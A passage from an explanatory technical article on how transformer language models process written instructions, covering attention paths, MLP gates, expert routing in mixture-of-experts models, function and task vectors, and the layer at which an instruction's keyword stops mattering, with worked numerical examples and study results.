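They also found entries that look like mistakes. A head that raises the probability of "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because it computes where to read separately from what to write, so it cannot treat the three words as one unit. A path is therefore a unit of the model's arithmetic and need not match any phrase or rule a person would recognise.

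The same multiplication works between any two components. The output matrix of an earlier component times the input matrix of a later one gives what Elhage and colleagues call virtual weights, which measure how strongly the later component reads what the earlier one writes. Each head typically works in only 64 or 128 of the stream's dimensions, so two heads can use separate subspaces and barely affect each other. A large virtual weight doesn't guarantee a useful connection, because if features overlap, as the superposition hypothesis holds, some connections may be side effects of the overlap.

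### Counting paths

In a model with 12 layers of 12 heads, the size of the smallest GPT-2, a path can pass through one of the 12 heads at each layer or skip the layer through the residual stream. That makes 13 options per layer and $13^{12}$ paths in all, about 23 trillion. The count leaves out the MLPs, and it ignores the different token positions at which a path could stop on the way. Dong and colleagues give the number of paths that pass through exactly $l$ heads in a model with $L$ layers of $H$ heads:

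$$\binom{L}{l} H^l$$

For the 12-layer model, this gives one path through no heads, 144 through one head and 9,504 through two. About three quarters of all the paths go through 11 or 12 heads.

These trillions of paths share 144 heads. Each head lies on one thirteenth of the paths, or about 1.8 trillion, and removing it removes all of them. It also changes the vectors that later heads use to compute their attention proportions, so paths that don't include the removed head can also grow or shrink. Because so many paths depend on the same heads, an instruction could hardly switch individual paths on and off.

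Most long paths may contribute little. An attention head outputs a weighted average over tokens, and repeated averaging makes the outputs more alike. Dong and colleagues proved that, under a condition on the size of the weights, the vectors at all positions in an attention-only network without a residual stream converge extremely fast as layers are added. They then trained transformers to memorise random labels, sort letters, and find the outermost points of a set. Random samples of paths through a single head, used on their own, reached accuracies above 80, 60 and 65 per cent respectively, while long paths did little better than guessing. Those models had only six layers with two or three heads each.

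Elhage and colleagues tested how much two-head paths affect the predictions of a two-layer language model. They ran the model once and saved all the attention proportions. In further runs, they held these proportions fixed, controlled which head outputs could reach later heads, and compared the predictions with and without the two-head paths. These paths made only a small difference, although the researchers suspect that they matter more in larger models.

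Following an instruction may require attention heads to act in sequence. Bigoulaeva and colleagues could restore much of a model's performance on a task by patching in activations from the instruction's last token, the full stop. Any path from the word "antonym" to the answer through the full stop has to pass through at least two heads, one that moves information from "antonym" to the full stop and another that moves it to a later token.

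### How the prompt sets attention proportions

A dense model has no router, so it applies all its weight matrices to every token. The prompt can change only the numbers that multiply those matrices, and the simplest of these are the attention proportions.

Suppose a head's queries and keys have four entries, so that the divisor in the attention formula is 2. At "small", the query is (2, 0, 1, 0). The keys and the resulting proportions are as follows:

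| Token | Key | Query times key, divided by 2 | Proportion |
|---|---|---|---|
| "antonym" | (1, 0, 2, 0) | 2 | 0.67 |
| full stop | (1, 3, 0, 0) | 1 | 0.24 |
| "small" | (0, 1, 0, 2) | 0 | 0.09 |

If "comparative", with the key (0, 2, 0, 1), replaces "antonym", its score is 0 and the proportions become 0.21, 0.58 and 0.21. The full stop's share more than doubles although its score is unchanged, because the proportions must add up to one. The size of a path therefore depends on every token the head can draw on, including tokens not on the path.

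Elhage and colleagues suggest a thought experiment to separate the two roles of attention. We run the model once, record the proportions, and run it again with the proportions frozen. In an attention-only model without rescaling, the logits in the second run are a linear function of the tokens, so the model is nonlinear only in how it computes the proportions.

An early head can influence a later one in two ways. It can write something that the later head copies onward, as in the two-head paths of the toy model. It can also write something that changes the later head's queries or keys, and therefore where that head reads. The second kind of influence never appears as a separate term in the expansion of the logits.

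Induction heads, which Elhage and colleagues discovered in their two-layer models, continue repeated text. If "Aunt Sally" occurred earlier and the current token is "Aunt", an induction head raises the score of "Sally". A head in the first layer has already copied information about each token to the position after it, so the key at "Sally" contains information about "Aunt". The query at the second "Aunt" matches that key, and the induction head copies "Sally". The path that raises the score of "Sally" may run through the induction head alone, but without the first-layer head, the induction head would read from the wrong position.

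The word "antonym" could work similarly. It might contribute little along any path of its own and still determine the answer by changing where the heads at "small" read from. Measuring only the paths that start at "antonym" would then understate its effect.

### Gates in the MLPs

The expansion stops at the MLPs, which hold about two thirds of the weights in a standard transformer. Their function $\sigma$ is nonlinear, so $\sigma(u + v)$ does not generally equal $\sigma(u) + \sigma(v)$ for two vectors $u$ and $v$, and we can no longer separate the contributions of different paths.

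The same property lets an MLP respond to combinations of features. After the first layer of the toy model, the vector at "small" is (1, 1) in the antonym prompt and (1, −1) in the comparative prompt. Suppose an MLP with two neurons follows. The first computes adjective + task − 1, the second computes adjective − task − 1, and $\sigma$ replaces negative results with zero. The antonym prompt then gives the neurons the values 1 and 0, and the comparative prompt gives them 0 and 1. If the first neuron's output weights raise the score of "big" and the second's raise the score of "smaller", each instruction leads to a different answer. Both neurons stay at zero when only the adjective, (1, 0), or only the task, (0, 1), is present.

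Once we know which neurons are active, the MLP becomes a linear map again, apart from constants:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) = W_2\,D(h)\,(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$$

$D(h)$ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each active neuron and a 0 for each inactive one. It is the only matrix here that depends on the input. The vector (1.2, 0.9) activates the same neuron as (1, 1), so the MLP applies the same linear map to both. Each neuron switches on at a flat boundary. These boundaries divide the space of possible inputs into flat-sided regions called polytopes, and the MLP applies one linear map within each. An MLP with $n$ neurons has at most $2^n$ patterns of active neurons. A later note on the article by Elhage and colleagues mentions the "polytope lens" of Black and colleagues, who propose these regions as an alternative to superposition, or at least another perspective on it.

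On this view, the antonym and comparative prompts can put the vector at "small" into different polytopes. The MLP then applies a different linear map in each case, although $W_1$ and $W_2$ stay the same.

Many current models have no sharp boundaries, however. Their MLPs use a function called SwiGLU, which Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, write as:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) = W_{\text{down}}\big(\mathrm{Swish}(W_{\text{gate}}h)\odot W_{\text{up}}h\big), \qquad \mathrm{Swish}(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}$$

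The symbol $\odot$ multiplies the two lists of numbers entry by entry. The gate opens and closes gradually. An input of 2 gives 1.76, and an input of −2 gives −0.24. Each neuron is now a product of two readings of the same vector. If one reading depends mainly on the task and the other mainly on the adjective, the instruction scales how much of the adjective's information gets through. The map also changes a little with every change in the input, so no single linear map is exact over any region of inputs.

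### One prompt as a linear map

Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, extends the freezing trick to a whole modern model. For one prompt, he holds three kinds of numbers at the values they take in the normal run: the attention proportions, the output of the Swish gates, and the divisors in the rescaling steps. With these fixed, everything that remains is linear in the embeddings. The model's final vector $y^*$ is then a sum with one matrix for each token of the prompt:

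$$y^* = \sum_i J_i^+(x^*)\,x_i^*$$

Here $x_i^*$ is the embedding of token $i$. The matrix $J_i^+$ is in effect the sum of all the paths that start at token $i$, with every coefficient set to its value for this prompt. Golden computed these matrices for models of up to 70 billion parameters from several families, including Llama 3, Qwen 3 and OLMo-2. In the models he checked, the reconstructed output had a relative error of about one in a million, or one in a thousand when the model ran at lower numerical precision.

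The map holds only for the prompt it comes from. For example, suppose we take $f(x) = x \cdot x$ and freeze the first factor at $x = 3$. This gives the linear map "multiply by 3", which is correct at 3 but gives 9.3 instead of 9.61 at 3.1, and 12 instead of 16 at 4. The errors arise because the frozen factor should change with the input. Similarly, replacing "antonym" with "comparative" in a prompt changes the proportions, gates and divisors, so every matrix needs computing again. This includes the matrices for the tokens before "comparative", because the paths from those tokens to the output pass through later positions, where the coefficients have changed.

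The word "locally" in the title of Golden's paper is misleading. In a network that divides its input space into polytopes, one linear map applies throughout each polytope, but Golden points out that each of his matrices is nearly exact at a single point, and the matrix for a point a short distance away can be very different.

Exact reproduction is also a weak result in itself, because for any nonzero input vector and any output vector, some matrix maps the first to the second. Golden's matrices are more informative than arbitrary ones because they come from the model's own weights and coefficients. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", a few directions account for most of what each matrix does, and in the later layers many of these directions correspond to words such as "bridge", "highway" and "Golden".

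In a pilot experiment, he applied a matrix from the phrase "The Golden Gate" to other prompts. Llama 3.1 8B then wrote about a trail called the "Bright Golden Gate Bridge" in the Grand Canyon. So a fixed matrix can carry the phrase's topic into a new prompt, but it doesn't reproduce what the model would normally compute there.

Another difficulty in using these matrices to study instructions is that Golden freezes the gates and proportions and lets the values vary, so a word's own matrix captures little of its effect if the word works mainly by changing gates or proportions. If "antonym" acts by changing how the model processes "small", much of its effect will be in the matrix for "small".

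### Routers that skip weights

In a mixture-of-experts model, the input decides which weights the model uses at all, because routers select among MLPs called experts. Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, describe the standard design. The router multiplies the vector $h$ at a token by a matrix $W_r$ to get one score per expert, and softmax turns the scores into proportions $g_i$. The layer runs only the $k$ experts with the largest proportions and adds up their outputs:

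$$g = \mathrm{softmax}(W_r h), \qquad y = \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{top } k} g_i\,E_i(h)$$

With four experts, scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, and $k = 2$, the proportions are 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. The output is 0.64 times the first expert's result plus 0.24 times the second's. The layer doesn't apply the other two experts' weights to this token. Some models first rescale the two selected proportions so that they add up to one.

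According to Lasy and colleagues, a typical layer has between 8 and 128 experts, and such models can use as little as 2 to 15 per cent of their parameters for a given input. All of the top ten models with disclosed architectures in one ranking used this design, according to Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026) in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*.

The router selects experts separately for every token at every expert layer, so a prompt has no single route. "Antonym" and "small" each have their own sequence of experts. The instruction can influence which experts are selected for "small" only through attention, which brings some of the instruction's content to that position before the router processes the vector.

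The router's scores are a linear function of the residual vector, so some directions in the vector have no effect on them. Ye and colleagues use this to split each vector into a part the router can read and a part it cannot. For example, if the stream had two entries and the router read only the first, changing the second would not affect which expert was selected. In six real models, the readable part predicted the top expert at the same layer about 99 per cent of the time, as it should by construction, but predicted the top expert at the next layer only about 35 per cent of the time. The unreadable part predicted the next layer's top expert 65 to 75 per cent of the time. Much of the information that determines a token's later route is therefore already in the stream, in a form that the current router cannot use.

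### What experts specialise in

Researchers have long disagreed about whether experts specialise by topic, by token or by something else, and recent results suggest that all the simple answers are incomplete. If each expert handled one kind of task, for example, the instruction "state its antonym" might send the word "small" to an antonym expert.

Routing depends on a token's context as well as its identity. *Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models* (2025) compares pairs of sentences that share a word. The model's choices of experts overlap less when the word has different senses in the two sentences than when it has the same sense. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) gives an extreme case from a model with 1,024 experts per layer, where 86 per cent of the experts for "bank" differ between a river context and a financial one.

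The evidence that the path depends on topic is clearest in the neurons within experts. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, measured how much each neuron contributes to the output, including the weight the router gives its expert. They then selected the 6.25 per cent of neurons in each layer that contributed most on samples of text about mathematics, medicine, code and other domains. Across six models, two samples from the same domain shared 58 to 74 per cent of these neurons, while samples from different domains shared 15 to 24 per cent. Random selection would give an overlap of about 6 per cent.

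The neurons for a domain are spread unevenly over experts that also serve other domains. Between 13 and 23 per cent of experts held a disproportionate share of a domain's own neurons, and the router sent more of that domain's tokens to them. This explains how earlier studies could find that routing varies with topic without finding experts devoted to one topic. Some of the overlap between domains came from tokens that occur in all of them, which fits the view that token identity matters too.

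Zhou and colleagues also compared formats, which are closer to what an instruction changes. Two samples of multiple-choice questions shared 67 per cent of their top neurons on average, and two samples of free-form tasks shared 61 per cent. A multiple-choice sample and a free-form sample, matched for content or language, shared only 35 per cent. The formats differ in both wording and task, so these figures do not show how much of the drop comes from the task and how much from its usual wording.

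The same problem affects *Task-Conditioned Routing Signatures in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026), which summarises each prompt by how often the model uses each expert. In the open model OLMoE, prompts from the same task category had similar summaries, and a linear classifier could tell the categories apart. But prompts for different tasks usually contain different words. The antonym and comparative pair would be a harder test, because the query and most of the instruction stay the same.

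Herbst and colleagues argue that experts specialise in narrow operations, such as closing brackets in the typesetting language LaTeX. They had one language model describe each of hundreds of experts from passages in which that expert was highly active, and a second model test the descriptions on new passages.

Lasy and colleagues found less clear evidence that experts specialize by subject. For each expert, they took the 20 sparse-autoencoder features that best predicted when the router would select it, and sorted the features into about 50 groups by meaning. An expert that handled only one subject would have all 20 features in one group, and random assignment would spread them over about 17 groups. The averages were 11.3 groups in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE, closer to random than to a single subject.

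They suggest two reasons. Unrelated subjects rarely occur together, so they interfere less when they share an expert. Training also usually rewards using experts evenly, which can spread a single document's tokens over many of them. The two studies may be compatible, since the passages that activate an expert most could show only the most prominent of its roles. Still, Lasy and colleagues' result makes it risky to name an expert after one function.

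An expert's place in a sequence may be more informative than the expert alone. Ye and colleagues followed the colon through the 48 layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B and found visibly different sequences of experts depending on whether it introduced a list or explanation, separated hours from minutes, or marked a type in Python code. In gpt-oss-20b, they grouped tokens that shared a top expert at each of nine consecutive layers. One group contained "overseas" and two Chinese expressions with the same meaning.

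With 32 experts per layer, there are about 35 trillion possible sequences of nine experts, so tokens that share a sequence are bound to be similar in some way. The kind of similarity is more informative. When Ye and colleagues clustered the part of the vector that the router reads, ten tokens sampled from a cluster included 4.3 different tokens on average. For the other part of the vector, the average was 1.1, so those clusters mostly contained repetitions of one token. Routing in the middle layers therefore seems to reflect what a token does in its context more than how it is written.

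*The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026) offers an explanation for the mixed evidence. Routers respond to the geometry of the residual vectors, so experts appear to specialise in whatever those vectors encode at a given depth. If the vector at "small" encodes the requested task by the tenth layer, that layer's router can respond to it, but ordinary training does not require one expert per task.

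*A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers* (2026) reports that, in small experiments, ordinary training produced diffuse routing with no clear match between tasks and experts. Adding a training objective that rewards task-based routing sent most of each task's tokens to a specific expert, with similar accuracy. A model can therefore have something like a separate track for each task if developers train for it.

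### Paths, circuits and expert routes

A path, a circuit and an expert route describe different aspects of the same run. A path is one term in the expansion, such as the chain from "antonym" through head $a$ at the full stop and head $b$ at "small". The path exists because of the architecture, and the prompt affects only its size.

Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, define circuits as smaller subnetworks responsible for specific behaviours. Calling something a circuit is therefore an empirical claim. Someone who proposes a circuit for antonyms has to show that its components account for the answers over many adjectives, for example by patching or removing them. One circuit can contain very many paths, and other paths through the same heads may serve other purposes. Elhage and colleagues also use the word "circuit" for the pairs of matrices inside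 a single head that determine where it reads and what it writes.

An expert route is the list of experts that process one token at successive layers. It exists only in mixture-of-experts models and does not identify which attention heads matter. Two tokens with the same route can still produce different outputs, because the experts receive different vectors.

Bigoulaeva and colleagues describe instructions as selecting circuits, and other researchers trace high-ranking paths from an instruction's tokens or draw attribution graphs. In a dense model, this selection can only mean that the instruction changes coefficients, so that some components affect the answer more and others less. Selection in this sense does not require the model to skip any weights.

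The railway picture wrongly suggests that the rest of the network is idle and that paths are as separate as railway tracks. Paths share heads, so changing one head affects a large fraction of them. Sawant and Krejčí describe a transformer as a collection of "relatively independent computational paths", which understates how connected the paths are. They also share matrices, and softmax divides a fixed total of attention among them, so when one gets more, others get less.

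The path is only partly set before the model reaches "small", unlike a railway route whose points are set before the train arrives. The keys and values at the instruction's tokens are already complete by then, but the model computes the attention proportions, gates and expert choices at "small" layer by layer as it processes the word, because they depend on the vector at that position.

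## Vectors that carry the task

For simple tasks, the information that attention heads carry from an instruction to later positions can be compact. Researchers have condensed a task into one vector and inserted it into a run whose prompt contained only the query, and the model often answered correctly.

Researchers first found vectors that carry a task by using prompts with examples rather than instructions. In this setup, called in-context learning, the prompt lists solved cases followed by an unsolved one, such as "hot → cold, big → small, tall →". The model infers the rule and answers "short".

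### One vector in place of the examples

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, proposed that the model splits this work in two. In the lower layers it condenses the examples $S$ into a vector $\theta$ that does not depend on the query $x$. In the remaining layers it applies the rule encoded in $\theta$ to the query:

$$T([S,x]) = f(x;\,\theta(S))$$

Here $T$ is the whole transformer and $f$ is the part that applies the rule. The architecture does not require this split, because heads at every layer can use both the examples and the query.

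To test the idea, they ended a list of examples with a dummy query and saved the residual vector at the final arrow after a middle layer. They then ran the model on only the real query and an arrow, and replaced the arrow's vector at the same layer with the saved one. For antonyms, a vector saved from "hot → cold, big → small, fast →" would replace the arrow's vector in "tall →". The saved vector comes from a run without "tall", so it cannot contain the answer, and the second run has no examples.

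The 18 tasks included translation, grammar, general knowledge and simple operations on letters and lists. Across seven models, this procedure kept about 80 to 90 per cent of the accuracy the models reached with the examples in the prompt. Without the vector, the figure was 10 to 20 per cent. Hendel and colleagues called $\theta$ a task vector. Other researchers use the term for a direction in weight space, but here it always means an activation.

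### Building a function vector

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, found a similar effect at the same time. They averaged the residual vector at the last token over many antonym prompts and added the average at layer 12 of GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. Given only a query, GPT-J then produced the right antonym 24 per cent of the time. To get a more effective vector, they looked for the attention heads that carry information about the task to the last token.

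They began with prompts that the model answered correctly. For each head $j$ in layer $\ell$, they averaged the head's output at the last token over the set $P_t$ of successful prompts for task $t$:

$$\bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j} = \frac{1}{|P_t|}\sum_{p\,\in P_t} a_{\ell j}(p)$$

Next they ran the model on a corrupted prompt $\tilde p$, in which they had shuffled the answers so that "hot → cold, big → small" became "hot → small, big → cold". They replaced the output of a single head with that head's average and measured how much the probability of the right answer $y$ increased:

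$$\text{score}(\ell, j) = f(\tilde p \mid a_{\ell j} := \bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j})[y] - f(\tilde p)[y]$$

In this formula $f$ stands for the model's output probabilities. If the probability of "short" rises from 0.05 to 0.08, the head scores 0.03 on that prompt. They averaged these scores over prompts and tasks and kept the set $\mathcal{A}$ of heads with the highest averages, which for GPT-J meant 10 of its 448 heads. The function vector is the sum of the average outputs of these heads:

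$$v_t = \sum_{(\ell, j)\,\in \mathcal{A}} \bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j}$$

Every task uses the same heads, and only the averages differ. A vector for antonyms and a vector for comparatives would therefore be two sums over the same ten heads. To apply a function vector, Todd and colleagues added it to the residual stream at the last token, about a third of the way up the model. Its effect on accuracy, averaged over six tasks, was as follows:

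| Model | Shuffled examples | Shuffled examples plus vector | Query alone | Query plus vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 39% | 91% | 6% | 58% |
| GPT-NeoX | 33% | 91% | 7% | 57% |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 52% | 97% | 8% | 84% |

These figures cover only queries that the model answers correctly when given ten good examples, so they measure how much of an existing ability the vector recovers.

The antonym vector also worked in ordinary sentences and could override a prompt for a synonym. After the words "The word x can be understood as a synonym for", GPT-J gave an antonym within five tokens in 2 per cent of cases without the vector and 53 per cent with it.

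### What a function vector encodes

A function vector seems to trigger computation in the layers after it is added, rather than point to the answer itself, because it loses most of its effect when added in the late layers. It also can't be a fixed shift from each word to its answer. If adding a vector $d$ turned "big" into "small", adding it again would have to turn "small" back into "big", so $2d$ would be zero.

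Researchers can multiply an intermediate vector by the unembedding matrix to see which words score highest, a method known as the logit lens. For GPT-J's antonym vector, the top words were "lesser", "counterpart", "wrong", "negate" and "destroy", but these words do not account for the vector's effect. Todd and colleagues built another vector to match the probabilities of the top 100 tokens, and it produced the right antonym 5 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent for the original. A vector that matched the probabilities of all 50,000 or so tokens reached 40 per cent.

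In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) found the same gap in newer models from three families. Nadaf used a simpler vector, calculated by subtracting the average residual vector without examples from the average with them. Some of these vectors raised accuracy above 90 per cent even though their top words made no sense together.

Adding and subtracting function vectors can sometimes produce a vector for a combined task. To get a vector for "give the capital of the last country in the list", Todd and colleagues took the vector for the capital of the first country, added the one for copying the last item, and subtracted the one for copying the first. The resulting vector reached 60 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent for a vector extracted from examples of the combined task. For translating the last word into French, the vector made by arithmetic did worse, reaching 6 per cent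 compared with 16 per cent for the extracted vector.

### From examples to written instructions

None of these experiments used an instruction such as "state its antonym". Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, extended the recipe to written instructions. The difficulty was to find an uninformative prompt for scoring the heads. Shuffling works for examples, but an instruction with its words shuffled would still contain "antonym". They replaced the whole instruction instead, with text of about the same length that the model found about equally probable. For the instruction "Create an opposing term", their replacements included these:

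| Kind of replacement | Example |
|---|---|
| Tokens sampled from the model | "Success bearings line example" |
| The beginning of a Wikipedia text | "In normal gas exchange" |
| An instruction for another task | "Change to past state" |

An instruction for another task still gives the model something to do, so using it as the replacement helps single out heads that respond to this particular task. The other two replacements can also pick out heads that respond to any task. The top heads differed little between the three replacements, and Davidson and colleagues averaged the scores.

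Davidson and colleagues studied 50 tasks, using instructions that a large Llama model wrote after seeing examples of each task. For each model under study, they kept the five instructions it followed best. They built each vector from the top 20 attention heads and added it a third of the way up the model. When the prompt contained only a query, adding the vector raised accuracy from below 20 per cent to above 50 per cent in the best models. The two instruction-tuned Llama models at the centre of the study reached 83 to 85 per cent with the instructions themselves, so the vector recovers only part of their effect.

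Instruction function vectors were weaker in base models. In the OLMo-2 family, they became more effective after supervised fine-tuning and again after preference training, but the final reinforcement learning stage made little difference. Several base models performed much better with vectors taken from their own tuned versions. These base models can apparently use such a vector even though they are worse at producing it from an instruction.

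### Instructions and examples compared

The recipe selects mostly different heads for instructions and examples, which suggests that the model doesn't turn both kinds of prompt into the same internal code. Of the top 20 heads, instructions and examples shared 7 in the Llama models with 3 billion parameters and 4 in those with 8 billion. This is more overlap than chance would produce, since two random sets of 20 would share fewer than one head on average in models of this size. The top heads for examples also had average scores two to five times as high as those of the top heads for instructions. This suggests that the model spreads its processing of an instruction over more heads.

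Davidson and colleagues then built mixed vectors by selecting heads with one kind of prompt and averaging those heads' outputs over the other kind. All the mixed vectors did worse than the ordinary ones, but heads selected with instructions, combined with outputs from examples, usually lost less accuracy than the reverse combination. The researchers conclude that the heads used for instructions play a minor part in learning from examples, while those used for examples are less useful for instructions. They take this as a sign that learning from examples is the more basic ability.

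This inference is open to doubt, because the mixed vectors differ in the source of the outputs as well as in the choice of heads, and examples generally produce stronger effects. The scores of individual heads show the problem. When each set of heads is tested on the other type of prompt, the instruction heads score higher in absolute terms, but the example heads score higher relative to the heads selected for that type. The instruction heads score 16 to 25 per cent as high as the selected heads on example prompts, while the example heads score 28 to 50 per cent as high as the selected heads on instruction prompts.

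Adding both vectors at the same layer gave higher accuracy than adding either alone in three of the four main models. When Davidson and colleagues added the same vector twice, it worked about as well as adding both in some models, so at least part of the gain comes from a stronger intervention, regardless of what the vectors contain. Doubling matched the combination less often when they chose the best layer for each model or tested the vectors on the other kind of prompt, so the two vectors probably also differ in useful content.

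Stating a task in words and showing it through examples do not seem to produce a single shared internal representation. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that a task vector is a linear combination of the examples in the prompt. This would help explain the difference, because an instruction contains no examples to combine, so its vector would have to arise in another way.

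### Evidence for a partly shared code

Even two sets of examples can produce different vectors for the same task. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) extracted function vectors for seven relations, including antonyms, from English examples, examples in another language and multiple-choice questions. Vectors for the same relation were nearly at right angles when one came from open-ended examples and the other from multiple-choice questions.

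One test used prompts that mixed antonyms with translations into French. For the query "salty", the antonym vector from English examples made "sweet" more likely. The vector from French examples made the beginnings of French words more likely, and the one from multiple-choice questions made an opening bracket more likely, because the answers to those questions had started with one. A function vector thus encodes something like the task together with the format of the examples it came from.

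Opiełka and colleagues also looked for heads whose outputs were similar for the same relation across formats. The sums of these outputs, which they call concept vectors, raised the probability of "sweet" by 35 to 54 percentage points in all three cases. These heads barely overlap with those behind function vectors, and the concept vectors had little effect unless the prompt already contained examples of the relation. So the model has a representation of antonyms that is largely independent of format, but it does not appear to make the model start the task.

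Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, found more overlap between instructions and examples. They applied the logit lens to each attention head to find "lexical task heads", whose output named the task. For antonyms, some heads produced "opposite" and "reverse". In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an average of 73 per cent of these heads were the same for both kinds of prompt, whereas Davidson and colleagues had found only 4 of 20 heads in common in that model.

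Their outputs also had similar effects whichever kind of prompt they came from. Yang and colleagues inserted the average outputs into prompts without task information and recovered between 10 and 90 per cent of performance, depending on the task.

The two studies are compatible because Davidson and colleagues chose heads by their effect on the answer, while Yang and colleagues chose them by the words in their output. Yang and colleagues report that their heads differ from those behind function vectors. Their criterion is also lenient, since a head qualifies if one of its top ten words is on a list of terms for the task in at least a tenth of the prompts. Still, the results count against the strong claim that instructions and examples share no internal representation.

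This shared part may help explain why wording matters, because two wordings of an instruction could activate the same lexical task heads to different degrees. Accuracy on the same antonym queries varied by a factor of up to four between prompts. Prompts that led to correct answers activated these heads more strongly, and amplifying the heads' outputs fixed some of the failures.

Luo, Darrell and Bar (2024), in *Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations*, go further and conclude that models that process both text and images map instructions and examples to similar task vectors. In Idefics2, a vector from an instruction worked about as well on image queries as one from five text examples, and averaging the two did 18 per cent better than using the examples alone. But two different vectors can trigger the same task, and averaging may have helped because they contained different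 information. The comparison with instructions covers one model and six tasks.

### What the method leaves out

The recipe scores a head by the probability of the answer's first token, which suits answers like "big" and "smaller" but not an instruction to write a letter or explain a proof. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (Li, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) tested task vectors on longer answers in Google's Gemma 3 models. Their effect often faded after the first word or two, especially when the prompt combined different tasks. With such prompts, the vector covered only the first task, and the model formed a vector for the next one later.

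The method also worked poorly on two short counting tasks. The models learned these tasks from examples, but the vectors recovered less than half of that accuracy. Li and colleagues suggest that counting requires the model to keep track of intermediate states, which it may not condense into one vector at one token. Separate methods, such as steering vectors for the format and length of the answer, handle other parts of an instruction.

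The location of the vector matters too. Li and colleagues found effective task vectors mainly at the colon just before the answer, although a probe could identify the task at nearly every formatting token they examined. Function vectors also come from the end of the prompt, after the query, whereas instruction vectors come from the end of the instruction, before the model has processed the query.

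Averaging removes whatever distinguishes one successful prompt from another. For instructions, Davidson and colleagues averaged over five wordings chosen because the model followed them well. The resulting vector can represent "antonym", but not the difference between "state its antonym" and "name a possible antonym". It also can't show what goes wrong when the model misunderstands an instruction. The method covers only attention heads, so it misses any task information that MLPs compute at the last token.

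The insertion layer is also an artificial choice. In an ordinary run, each head adds its output at its own layer, but the recipe sums outputs from different layers and adds them all at one layer. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, the instruction vector worked best at about half the model's depth, so a third of the way up appears to be a poor place to insert it. Choosing the best layer for each model raised accuracy but did not change the overall difference between instructions and examples.

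### Triggering a task and normally carrying it out

A vector that can trigger a task is not necessarily the one the model uses on an ordinary prompt. For example, when Idefics2 was given text examples followed by an image, it was right 18 per cent of the time. When Luo and colleagues extracted a task vector from the same text examples and patched it into a run on the image, accuracy rose to 51 per cent. The examples had produced a usable vector, but the model made poor use of it in the ordinary run.

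The evidence that models use these vectors is better with text alone. Hendel and colleagues gave LLaMA examples of one task and inserted the vector for another. When the examples called for the past tense and the vector called for the "-ing" form, the model gave the "-ing" form 95 per cent of the time. The vector can therefore outweigh examples in the prompt, but a strong enough intervention might do this even if the model normally did the task another way.

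Removing the heads is a more direct test. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, replaced head outputs with averages over many tasks, which erases information specific to the current task. Across 12 models, removing function-vector heads this way reduced accuracy on prompts with ten examples far more than removing random heads. In models with over a billion parameters, removing induction heads, which continue repeated text, reduced accuracy only slightly more than removing random heads, as long as the top function-vector heads stayed intact. So models depend on function-vector heads to learn from examples, though they may not combine the heads' outputs into a single sum the way the recipe does.

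Yin and Steinhardt tested only prompts with examples. Davidson and colleagues added vectors to runs without instructions and showed that a vector extracted from sentences like "Given an adjective, state its antonym" can make the model perform the task. They did not remove the instruction heads from runs with instructions, so it remains unclear whether the model needs those heads to follow a written instruction.

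## When an instruction is read and when it takes effect

Each effect of an instruction inside a transformer occurs at some layer and at some position in the text. If "antonym" begins to affect the answer in the tenth layer, the change could occur at "small", at the last token of the prompt, or at both. "Early" can mean in a low layer or near the start of the text. Some studies that seem to disagree about when an instruction takes effect have measured different things.

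### The depth at which a keyword stops mattering

To find the depth, *Where does an LLM begin computing an instruction?* (Pola and Balasubramanian, 2025) uses pairs of prompts that differ only in a keyword. Both prompts in one pair list two facts, "glyph: sigma" and "fruit: orange", tell the model to return the value of the requested field, and then name the field. The right answer is "sigma" for "glyph" and "orange" for "fruit". In the other two tasks, the model names the person who wanted to go to a certain place, or gives the first or last letter of a word. The two keywords must have the same number of tokens so that every vector has a counterpart in the other prompt. The antonym and comparative instructions would probably need rewording to meet this condition.

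Pola and Balasubramanian saved the residual vectors at the keyword from a run on one prompt and patched them into a run on the other, one layer at a time. At each layer $\ell$, they counted how often the answer changed to that of the prompt the vectors came from:

$$\mathrm{FlipRate}_\ell = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[\hat y^{(n)}_\ell = y^{(n)}_S\big]$$

Here $N$ is the number of pairs, $\hat y_\ell$ is the most probable answer after the patch, and $y_S$ is the answer to the prompt that supplied the vectors. The bracket is 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise. If a patch at layer 5 switches 80 of 100 answers, the flip rate at that layer is 0.8.

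In Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, the flip rate was high from the first layers up to a certain depth and then fell to nearly zero. Pola and Balasubramanian call this depth the onset. They locate it by trying every possible break in the curve, replacing the values on each side with their mean, and keeping the break with the smallest squared error. For example, if the flip rates in six successive layers were 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.1, 0 and 0, the break would come after the third layer, with means of 0.87 and 0.03. This procedure finds a break even in a curve that declines steadily, so the evidence for a sharp onset comes from the shape of the curves, not the fit.

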